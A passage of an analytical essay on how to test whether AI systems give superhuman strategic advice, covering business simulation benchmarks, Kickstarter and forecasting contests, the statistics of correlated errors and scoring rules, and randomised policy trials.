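Adding clients hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes, even a million decisions provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones. To detect an edge of 5 percentage points from 4,000 decisions, the correlation must be no higher than about 0.001. Nobody has measured this correlation for strategic advice, but it could easily be higher among companies that share an economy as well as an adviser. A control group removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone equally, but not of the adviser's own repeated errors. A very large edge could still be detected, because 20 independent decisions are enough to distinguish a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

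Using a mixture of models would reduce the correlation, though perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

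Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of that agreement is justified, because a poor applicant should do badly everywhere, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can be far from independent. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), another study of hiring, warns that training methods which make models more consistent may also make their errors more alike. Training an adviser to pass consistency checks might therefore make its track record less informative.

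An adviser's success rate can also fall because its clients compete with each other, even if its advice is no worse. When two rivals for the same contract both follow the adviser, one of them will lose. If clients beat non-clients in 60 per cent of such contests, the adviser's success rate is 59 per cent when a tenth of a client's rivals also use it, 55 per cent when half do, and 50 per cent when they all do.

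The developer could count only the contests between clients and non-clients, if enough non-clients remained. But the advice may lose value as more clients follow it. Opening a shop in a neglected town may be an excellent move for the first client and ruinous for the twentieth. A trial with a few clients would then overstate how much the adviser can help many.

The argument from copying therefore works best for decisions that are frequent, similar and quick to resolve, made by clients who don't compete with each other, such as clinics in different cities choosing their opening hours. It works badly for the decisions most people call strategic. Wars, for example, are rare and differ greatly from one another, and one side may still lose even if both consult the same adviser.

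## Business strategy: simulations, prediction contests and company results

Companies report their profits every year, so anyone testing an AI strategist has a number to compare. Profit is a less reliable measure than a poker player's chip count, because a company can raise this year's profit by cutting research that would have made money ten years later. But accountants check the figure, and most owners agree that higher profit is better.

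Business lacks most of the other conditions that made games easy to test. Nobody can rerun a company's history, a new law or technology can change the rules halfway through, and a large investment may take a decade to pay off. Companies also start from unequal positions, so an AI in charge of a market leader will probably earn more than one in charge of a struggling rival, even if its decisions are worse. Rivals react, so a price cut that works against a passive competitor may start a price war with an alert one.

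### How long a company has to do well

Books about great companies usually pick firms with long runs of high profits and look for what they have in common. Some of those firms may have been lucky. Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* criticizes studies of success for asserting what counts as great performance without working out how often chance would produce it.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, did that calculation for US companies from 1965 to 2008. They compared the companies' records with a Markov chain, a model in which a company's rank next year depends only on its rank this year and chance. Every company in the model faces the same odds, so none has lasting skill.

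*Lucky or Good?* (2010) reports that an earlier version of the research examined 865 companies with at least 11 years of data. After adjusting for industry, size and other factors, the researchers found 45 that had ranked in the top tenth in five or more years. Whether 45 is a lot depends on how long luck lasts. The table shows how many chance alone would produce if all 865 companies had exactly 11 years of data.

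| Chance that a company in the top tenth is still there a year later | Companies with five or more top years by luck |
|---|---|
| 10% (last year makes no difference) | 2 |
| 50% | 36 |
| 60% | 51 |

If each year's results were independent of the last, 45 companies would be overwhelming evidence of skill. But if luck keeps half of the top companies at the top from one year to the next, it accounts for most of the 45, and at 60 per cent it accounts for all of them. These rates are only illustrations, but good luck in business often lasts for years. For example, a company might sign a cheap long-term lease just before rents rise.

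The advantage from early luck can also build up. A shop that happens to be busy in its first month gets more reviews, which bring in more customers. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that inferring skill from a long run of success requires allowing for how strongly early advantages build up. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, studied 6,772 firms over 25 years and found that only a very small minority performed exceptionally well, and that this very rarely lasted.

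A company's record would be much more informative about an AI strategist if the developer named the company in advance. If a company in the top tenth has a 50 per cent chance of staying there each year, a company picked at random has only a 0.6 per cent chance of spending the next five years there. The chance is about 3 per cent if the company is already in the top tenth when the AI takes over. But among 10,000 companies, about 60 would spend all five years in the top tenth by luck, and a developer with many clients could pick one of them afterwards to advertise.

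A convincing record would show that the company did better than expected from luck alone, but the company might have done just as well or better under the best human chief executives.

### Eight years at a battery company

In a simulation, everyone can run the same company from the same starting point. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 LLMs on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use to teach strategy.

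The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. The company earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established batteries. Supercapacitors need several years of research before many customers want them, but sales can then grow very quickly. A player who invests too much in them too early may run out of money. The company also fires a player who misses sales forecasts badly or loses money three years in a row.

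The models got the same information as a human player and answered with 14 numbers for each simulated year. Allen and McDonald disguised the company, its products and its markets because some models already had information about the exercise. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. None gave useful advice when asked about the simulation under its new name.

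For comparison, Allen and McDonald collected the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading US business school between 2018 and 2025. The students had some help from a course they were taking on the dilemma that the simulation presents, but they played in their own time, usually for an hour or two, with no grade at stake. Their total profits averaged $62 million. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so a player could beat the average student and still be far behind the best one.

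Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student. Several models from 2024 and early 2025 did better, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the later models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all fell below the student average, although they were stronger than the earlier models on most other tests. They tended to make high profits from the old batteries and neglect supercapacitors. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated reason was to preserve limited capital for the core business.

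The project's public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes steady improvement followed by a recent decline. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, so later models may have reversed the trend again.

### How the score picks the winner

The simulation doesn't tell players what to maximise. Allen and McDonald therefore combined three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year, which they left out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They put each result on a scale from 0 to 1:

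scaled result = (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest values come from all the runs in the data. The composite score is the average of the three scaled results. Two invented players show how much this equal weighting matters.

| Player | Profit | Revenue | Final supercapacitor revenue | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on profit and 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
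| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 | **0.64** |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.57** | 0.54 |

The balanced player wins with equal weights, but the cautious player wins if profit counts for more than 47 per cent. Either weighting can be reasonable, depending on what the owner wants. An owner who plans to sell the company after eight years might care a lot about supercapacitors, because a buyer would pay for future growth, while one who depends on the yearly profits might prefer the cautious player.

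The scaling also lets a third player's result change which of two other players ranks higher, which can't happen in a chess match. Suppose a third player earns five times the previous record from supercapacitors. If the lowest result is zero, the cautious player's score for supercapacitors falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the balanced player's from 0.6 to 0.12. The cautious player now leads overall by 0.44 to 0.41.

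The rules for firing managers also affected the models' ranking. When Allen and McDonald switched firing off, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. o3-mini had done well partly because its careful pricing kept it from being fired, and that no longer helped once firing was off. The apparent decline of newer models therefore depends partly on the scoring and the rules.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Even when they couldn't be fired, GPT-5 and o3 earned little from supercapacitors. Allen and McDonald also told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the old business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the smaller models had without that instruction. If they had simply preferred profit to growth, a clear instruction should have helped more.

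Even proven superhuman play at Back Bay Battery, a closed game, would be little evidence of how a player would do at a real company. The simulation's designers decided that supercapacitors could succeed because they wanted to teach students how new technologies displace old ones. In reality, many promising technologies never succeed, and a manager would be right not to invest in those. The competition also follows a script, so the simulation can't test whether a player would outwit a rival who was trying to win.

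### Predicting which projects will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict real outcomes instead of invented ones. The forecasters had to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help launch new products. The researchers chose the projects while fundraising was still open and recorded the predictions publicly before anyone knew the results, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data.

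Each of 19 models compared all 30 projects in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29) per model. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without help from a computer.

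Csaszar and colleagues measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one exactly and about 0 when the forecaster is guessing.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

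Elsewhere the study puts the best investor's share of correct pairs at about 60 per cent, but 67 per cent fits a correlation of 0.45 better. The GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Two leading Claude models finished near the bottom of the LLMs, so strength on other tests did not reliably predict performance on this one.

### What 30 outcomes can support

The 870 comparisons all depend on the same 30 outcomes, so they provide less evidence than 870 independent comparisons would. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is 0.5 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 to 0.7 for the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues tested the gap between the two directly and got a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between Gemini and the managers was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001.

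Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and when a winner is picked after the results are in, its score tends to overstate its ability. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 26 new projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, while a version of GPT-5 that reasoned for longer scored 0.69. This confirms that some models can predict these outcomes well, but not that they are better than people, because no people took part in the second test.

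A simple rule that ranked every physical product above every software project, and made no other distinction, would have done almost as well. On the first set, which contained 13 physical products and 17 apps, websites and other software projects, it would have scored 0.63, higher than any of the human forecasters. Because the rule comes from looking at the results of the first set, only the second set is a fair test of it, and there it would have scored 0.58.

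The models' advantage may therefore have come largely from information about which kinds of project people usually support on Kickstarter. That information is useful, and the investors and managers apparently lacked it or didn't apply it. But using it is different from judging which of two similar gadgets has the better plan. A stricter test would compare only projects of the same type, such as gadgets or apps, and would need far more than 30 projects.

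The managers did much better by another measure. Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures correctly, so Csaszar and colleagues also calculated what share of the money raised by the real top five projects went to those in each forecaster's top five. The managers' combined ranking captured 85 per cent, similar to many of the best models, while the best investor's captured 50 per cent. But two projects, a control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 per cent of the top five's money, so this measure mostly shows whether a forecaster picked those two.

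All the forecasters used the same 500-word summaries, which left out names, pictures, videos and the amount raised so far. This was fair in that everyone had the same information, but it removed things that people may be good at judging, such as whether a product looks attractive or its inventor seems trustworthy. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which could have made them easier for other models to interpret. The instructions also differed slightly, because the models were told to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' survey described the projects as start-up ventures, although a heading in the summaries could mention crowdfunding.

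Money raised is also a limited measure of strategy, because a project can attract a lot of pledges and then lose money on every unit it makes. The forecasters chose among other people's plans and didn't have to invent a product, set its price or respond when a rival copied it. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They compare their result with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov but don't claim that AI has reached the same point in strategy, partly because nobody knows who the best human business forecaster is.

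Their study also casts some doubt on the common advice to have a person check the AI's answer. When they averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation was 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone (0.74). With 30 projects, that drop could easily be chance. Averaging two finished rankings is also a crude way to combine judgments, because neither ranking is revised in light of the reasons behind the other.

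### Expert ratings and trials at work

Strategies take time to produce results, so many studies ask experts to rate them instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared business plans written by an LLM with plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme. They concluded that the LLM could write and evaluate plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But if the experts can't tell which plans will succeed, a high rating shows only that they found a plan convincing.

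Allen and McDonald describe a trial at Boston Consulting Group that tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants. On tasks that suited the model, it raised the quality of their work by more than 40 per cent. On a business case that required them to combine messy information about a company, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation. They still finished faster and received higher marks for their write-ups, so someone who read only the reports would have concluded that the AI had helped.

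In a similar trial at Procter & Gamble, researchers randomly assigned 776 employees to develop product ideas with or without GPT-4. Independent experts rated the ideas from people with AI 0.37 standard deviations higher. Lakhani reports in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) that individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Because assignment was random, the AI probably caused the improvement. The trial doesn't show whether the ideas would have sold, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

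A randomised trial of an AI adviser could measure profit directly if the clients were small shops. If the standard deviation of yearly profits were 80 per cent of the average, researchers would need about 1,000 shops with the adviser and 1,000 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. Such a trial would be large but possible. To test whether the advice was superhuman, the best human consultants the researchers could hire would have to advise the shops without the AI, and they would need as much time and information as the AI had.

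### The argument over whether AI can do strategy

In March 2026, the journal *Strategy Science* published a debate on this question, a set of short essays by Chatterji and colleagues. Felipe Csaszar, who also led the Kickstarter study, answers yes, provided that researchers make strategy verifiable. A chess program improves by learning from wins and losses, and Csaszar argues that strategy has so far lacked a comparable signal. He proposes three kinds of test to supply one: predictions of real outcomes, expert comparisons of human and AI plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning.

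Some of these signals would be easy to collect but less reliable. One of his examples is predicting how share prices react when a company announces a new strategy. The reaction can be measured within hours, but it shows what investors expect from the strategy, not whether it will work. Expert comparisons have the problem seen in the consulting trial.

Csaszar also expects AI to benefit from searching far more options than people can. Chess and Go programs combine an imperfect evaluation of each position with a huge search, and he thinks a similar system could examine millions of business models. But a business program would have to estimate how customers and rivals will behave, whereas a chess program can use the rules to calculate exactly what position follows each move.

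Suppose a program rates 1,000 plans, its errors are about as large as the real differences between the plans, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the top-rated plan will be only half as far above the mean as the program predicts, though it will still be a good plan. The danger is greater if the program is occasionally very wrong, because the more plans it rates, the more likely the top-rated plan is to be one of those mistakes.

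Teppo Felin argues that AI can't devise good business strategy, because it learns from the past and from what is true of most companies, while a good strategy depends on a company's own theory of how to create value in a way others have missed. An LLM trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, he says, would reject Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of that writing did.

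That example is less decisive than it seems. Most scholars in 1633 also rejected Galileo's view, and Galileo had telescope observations that the imaginary LLM never receives. A fairer comparison would give the model those observations and ask which theory explained them better.

Felin also cites researchers in Zurich who have trained LLMs only on text from before a certain date, such as 1913. He argues that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and can't reason usefully about the future. Researchers could test his argument more directly by asking one of these models to rank companies founded just after its training text ends, then comparing its ranking with the prices investors paid at the time. The companies' results are already known, so nobody would have to wait for them.

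Felin's best evidence comes from venture capital. He cites a 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that investors who adopted machine-learning tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare, very large successes. This fits Felin's argument well, but the investors chose whether to adopt the tools, and the study wasn't specifically about LLMs. Felin also cites work by Gius, who found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. That is a good reason not to average the judges' scores, but an AI could also learn to look for disagreement.

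The Kickstarter results contradict Felin's claim that an LLM can produce nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how it is discussed in the training text. Gemini made useful predictions about projects that didn't exist when its training ended. The results don't contradict his narrower claim about novelty, because a system could learn a preference for physical products from past projects.

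A theoretical paper in the same special issue, *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, describes another way a good forecasting record could mislead. It models a market where every company lets an AI choose its strategy, and each AI sees results only for the strategies it has tried. The AIs eventually predict those results almost perfectly, but they may never try a better strategy that they wrongly dismissed early on. A manager could restart the search by introducing a new business model, although high profits would give the manager little reason to. The paper assumes that people can come up with such a model when the AI can't, so it doesn't help settle whether Felin is right.

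Csaszar's side would have better evidence if companies in several industries were randomly assigned strategies from either AI or leading human strategists, and the AI strategies earned more. One of his predictions is much more modest. He expects people working with AI to beat people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes. Even strong support for that prediction wouldn't show whether AI can handle the decisions whose outcomes are hardest to verify, which include many of the most important ones.

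To test Felin's side, researchers could have an AI and a group of experienced investors each choose from the same pool of unusual start-ups, and count the major successes. If about 1 per cent of such companies become major successes, the AI and the investors would each have to choose about 2,300 for researchers to reliably distinguish a success rate of 2 per cent from 1 per cent. The investors would have to write down their reasons in advance, because people remember the founders whose strange theories worked and forget the many whose theories didn't. Both sides of the debate would also have to agree beforehand on which start-ups count as unusual. Otherwise Felin could explain away any success the AI had by pointing to an older company that the start-up resembled.

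## Public policy: forecasts and randomised trials

Most company owners agree that higher profit is better, but citizens often disagree about what a policy should achieve. Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, and three years later everyone accepts that pay for the lowest earners has risen by 6 per cent and that 2 per cent of their jobs have disappeared. Some people will call this a success and others a failure. Rerunning the three years without the increase would show exactly what it had caused, but people could still disagree about how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth.

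A government could create a score by announcing that trade-off in advance. But politicians often vote for the same law in pursuit of different goals, which gives them reason to stay vague. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which a country would agree on a measure of welfare and then adopt the policies that, according to betting markets, would raise it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* mentions the difficulty of defining that measure as a long-standing objection.

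An adviser whose policies led to both higher pay and more jobs would win no matter how people weighed the two. But many policy choices involve a trade-off, and then anyone who claims that advice is superhuman has to name the goal, just as anyone who makes that claim about Diplomacy play has to name the scoring system.

### Forecasting as a repeated game

Forecasting contests are the nearest thing in public policy to a game that people can play repeatedly. Every entrant answers the same long list of questions, and the organisers decide in advance how to settle each one. People who disagree about policy can still agree on the answers, such as whether unemployment was above 5 per cent in June.

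The contest still needs a way to score probabilities. Meteorologists had this problem early, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that they had argued about how to judge forecasts for more than half a century. The usual measure now carries Brier's name:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows the scores of two invented forecasters on four questions.

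| Question | Happened? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5% in June | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Parliament passes the housing bill | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Central bank cuts rates by September | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Hospital waiting list falls this year | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | | 0.21 |

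B was closer on three questions out of four but lost overall because of one confident mistake.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Someone who believes 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 per cent, 0.25 for 50 per cent and 0.30 for 100 per cent. If the score were instead the distance between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the same person would do better by exaggerating, with an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent.

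### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from the company Cassi AI,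 had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore can't distinguish these systems from superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Superforecasters answered 200 questions in 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different ones. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions, so it compares the two groups indirectly, much as Elo ratings compare players who never met. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are competing against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges this weakness too and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

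Another problem with the questions taken from markets is that forecasters receive the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions did worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't require much independent insight.

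A contest on the website Metaculus gives a cleaner comparison because people and programs answered the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 99 shared questions from early 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their records, faced a team of ten AI programs from a field of 173. Metaculus chose the programs by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 couldn't have earned them a place. For a yes-or-no question, the score was:

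100 × ln(programs' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. The programs' average score was −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals gave the correct answer a probability of 70 per cent, this score means that the programs gave it about 69 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025 the programs scored −20, which in the same example means that they gave it about 57 per cent.

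The people narrowly won in 2026, but their lead could easily be chance. The published interval implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. The professionals did better individually. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten finished ahead of every individual program, though most of their confidence intervals overlapped with those of the best programs.

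AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest that ended in September 2026. As Hindustan Times points out, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had called earlier successes of this kind "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

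Progress has been quick. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model and predicted that AI would match them in November 2026. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean the model's were typically off by 13 percentage points. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, but no controlled match has shown they are better.

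Forecasters who are accurate on average can also be poor at a particular subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. One such surprise could be chance, but the same forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year. A government that relied on their overall accuracy to plan its AI policy would have been badly prepared.

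### Why a good forecaster can be a bad adviser

Ministers usually want to know what would happen under each option, which requires conditional forecasts such as "if this law passes, unemployment has a 30 per cent chance of exceeding 6 per cent". If the law passes, nobody can score the forecast for what would have happened without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes correctness about conditions that can occur from correctness about the rest.

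Even a conditional forecast that passes every possible check can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a government will decide next year whether to introduce a jobs programme. The economy is equally likely to be weak or healthy by then. The forecaster can't yet tell which, but the government will know before it decides.

| Economy | Chance that the government adopts the programme | High unemployment with it | High unemployment without it |
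|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Healthy | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The programme lowers the risk of high unemployment from 80% to 60% in a weak economy and from 20% to 10% in a healthy one. But if the government adopts it, the economy is probably weak (a 90% chance), so the correct forecast of high unemployment is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. If the government doesn't adopt it, the economy is probably healthy (also a 90% chance), and the correct forecast is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

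Over many such cases, high unemployment would follow 55 per cent of adoptions and 26 per cent of refusals, so both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A minister who used them to decide would reject the programme. Yet always adopting it would lead to high unemployment in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if it were never adopted.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this undermines Hanson's proposal. For example, a market might show a higher risk of nuclear war if the US president ordered a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Nobody could tell from the price how much of that increase came from the danger of the no-fly zone and how much came from what the order revealed about the president's mood and likely next steps.

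Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher-priced contract, pays holders of that contract $1 if the coin lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice given what people know at the start. But if the truth about B will come out before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, the buyer wins, and if it always lands tails, its price falls, the organiser flips A and the buyer gets a refund. When someone ran this as a real market, traders did price B far above A.

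In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts these examples but thinks governments can avoid the problem. The bias arises when information comes out between the forecast and the decision. Hanson would therefore announce the timing of each decision, let insiders trade, and hold a separate market just before the decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the jobs example, a forecast made once the state of the economy was known would compare 60 per cent with 80, or 10 with 20, and favour the programme either way. This is a good answer when forecasters know everything relevant that the government knows, but it is much less convincing for foreign policy, where ministers often act on secret intelligence.

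Advisers who want a good score may also have a reason to lie. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The expert will earn points for improving the forecast of whichever option the company chooses.

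If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring system can reliably reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including those that look bad.

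The AI systems that do well in contests may also be weaker at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant drop in accuracy on such questions around late 2025, and that a year later its experts still considered AI worse at them than top superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where it can reload a saved game and score the forecast for every option.

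### What a randomised trial recovers

Drawing lots solves both problems, because the choice then can't depend on the state of the economy and the results of every option can be observed. In 2008, Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nearly 90,000 signed up, so the state held a lottery, and researchers compared the winners with the losers.

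Many winners never completed an application or didn't qualify, so winning raised a person's chance of having Medicaid by only about 24 percentage points. The researchers therefore divided each difference between winners and losers by 0.24 to estimate the effect of the insurance itself. After about two years, insurance had reduced the rate of depression from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol, and insured people visited emergency departments about 40 per cent more often.

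These results narrowed the argument over Medicaid but didn't end it. Supporters could accurately cite the fall in depression, and critics the lack of measurable gains in physical health. The lottery also couldn't show what would happen if a whole country received insurance at once, because waiting times and doctors' pay might then change for everyone.

When a policy isn't assigned at random, researchers can compare a region that adopted it with one that didn't. If exam results rise by 5 points in a state that bans phones in schools and by 3 points in a neighbouring state that doesn't, the estimated effect is 2 points. This assumes that both states would have improved equally without the ban. If the first state introduced the ban as part of a wider school reform, the estimate will also include the effects of the rest of the reform.

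### Predicting the results of trials

Trials can also be used to test how well AI predicts the effects of policies, which an adviser needs to know. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent economic studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict the results. The full set had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose findings appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, to keep the answers out of its training data.

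GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half of a population. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The uncertainty ranges were also about the right width for five of the six models, with between 75 and 83 per cent of results falling inside ranges that should have contained 80 per cent.

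This is stronger evidence about policy advice than a contest on election results or oil prices, because the models had to predict the effects of an intervention. But Vivalt compared them only with simple rules, not with human experts, so the study can't show superhuman skill. The main analysis also used only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's method first produced, mostly because the rest had no clear match in the published results. Well-documented studies may also be the easiest to predict.

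In a direct test, an AI and experienced officials could each choose the best of five programmes before a trial of all five. The trial would also measure the programmes that neither side chose. If the AI's choice did better in 60 per cent of the trials where the two sides disagreed, about 194 such trials would give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. That is a lot for one government, but a group of countries could reach that number by pooling their results over several years.

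### Which policy questions can be tested

Trials work best for measures that a government can introduce in many places and later withdraw. A city can send two versions of a reminder letter to thousands of taxpayers and drop the less effective one. But a country has only one constitution at a time, and a treaty needs the agreement of other governments, which won't accept terms chosen at random. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so there is no untreated region to compare with, and businesses also react to what they expect the bank to do next.

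Short trials can also mislead about permanent policies. People who receive a basic income for two years know it will end, so few will give up a career because of it. More might do so if the payments were guaranteed for life.

| Time to an answer | Example | Best available test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Will parliament pass the housing bill? | Scored forecasts | Whether the bill is a good idea |
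| Months | Which reminder letter gets more people to pay their tax on time? | Randomised trial | Whether the effect wears off |
| One to five years | Does a tutoring programme raise exam results? | Randomised trial | Effects of offering it nationwide |
| Several years | Does a state's ban on phones in schools help pupils? | Comparison with other states | Whether the states would otherwise have changed equally |
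| Decades, and only roughly | Does an independent central bank keep inflation lower? | Comparison of a few dozen countries | Other differences between the countries |
| Never, for a single case | Was this constitution or treaty better than the alternative? | Dated predictions about its effects | What the alternative would have led to |
| Never | How much unemployment is lower inflation worth? | None | The goal itself |

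Forecasting contests don't yet cover long-term questions. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and a forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

A government can sometimes learn sooner whether a policy works by building a trial into its rollout. If it needs three years to open new clinics in every district, it can draw lots to decide the order. It can then make a fair comparison between districts with new clinics and those still waiting, for up to three years, and every district eventually gets its clinic.

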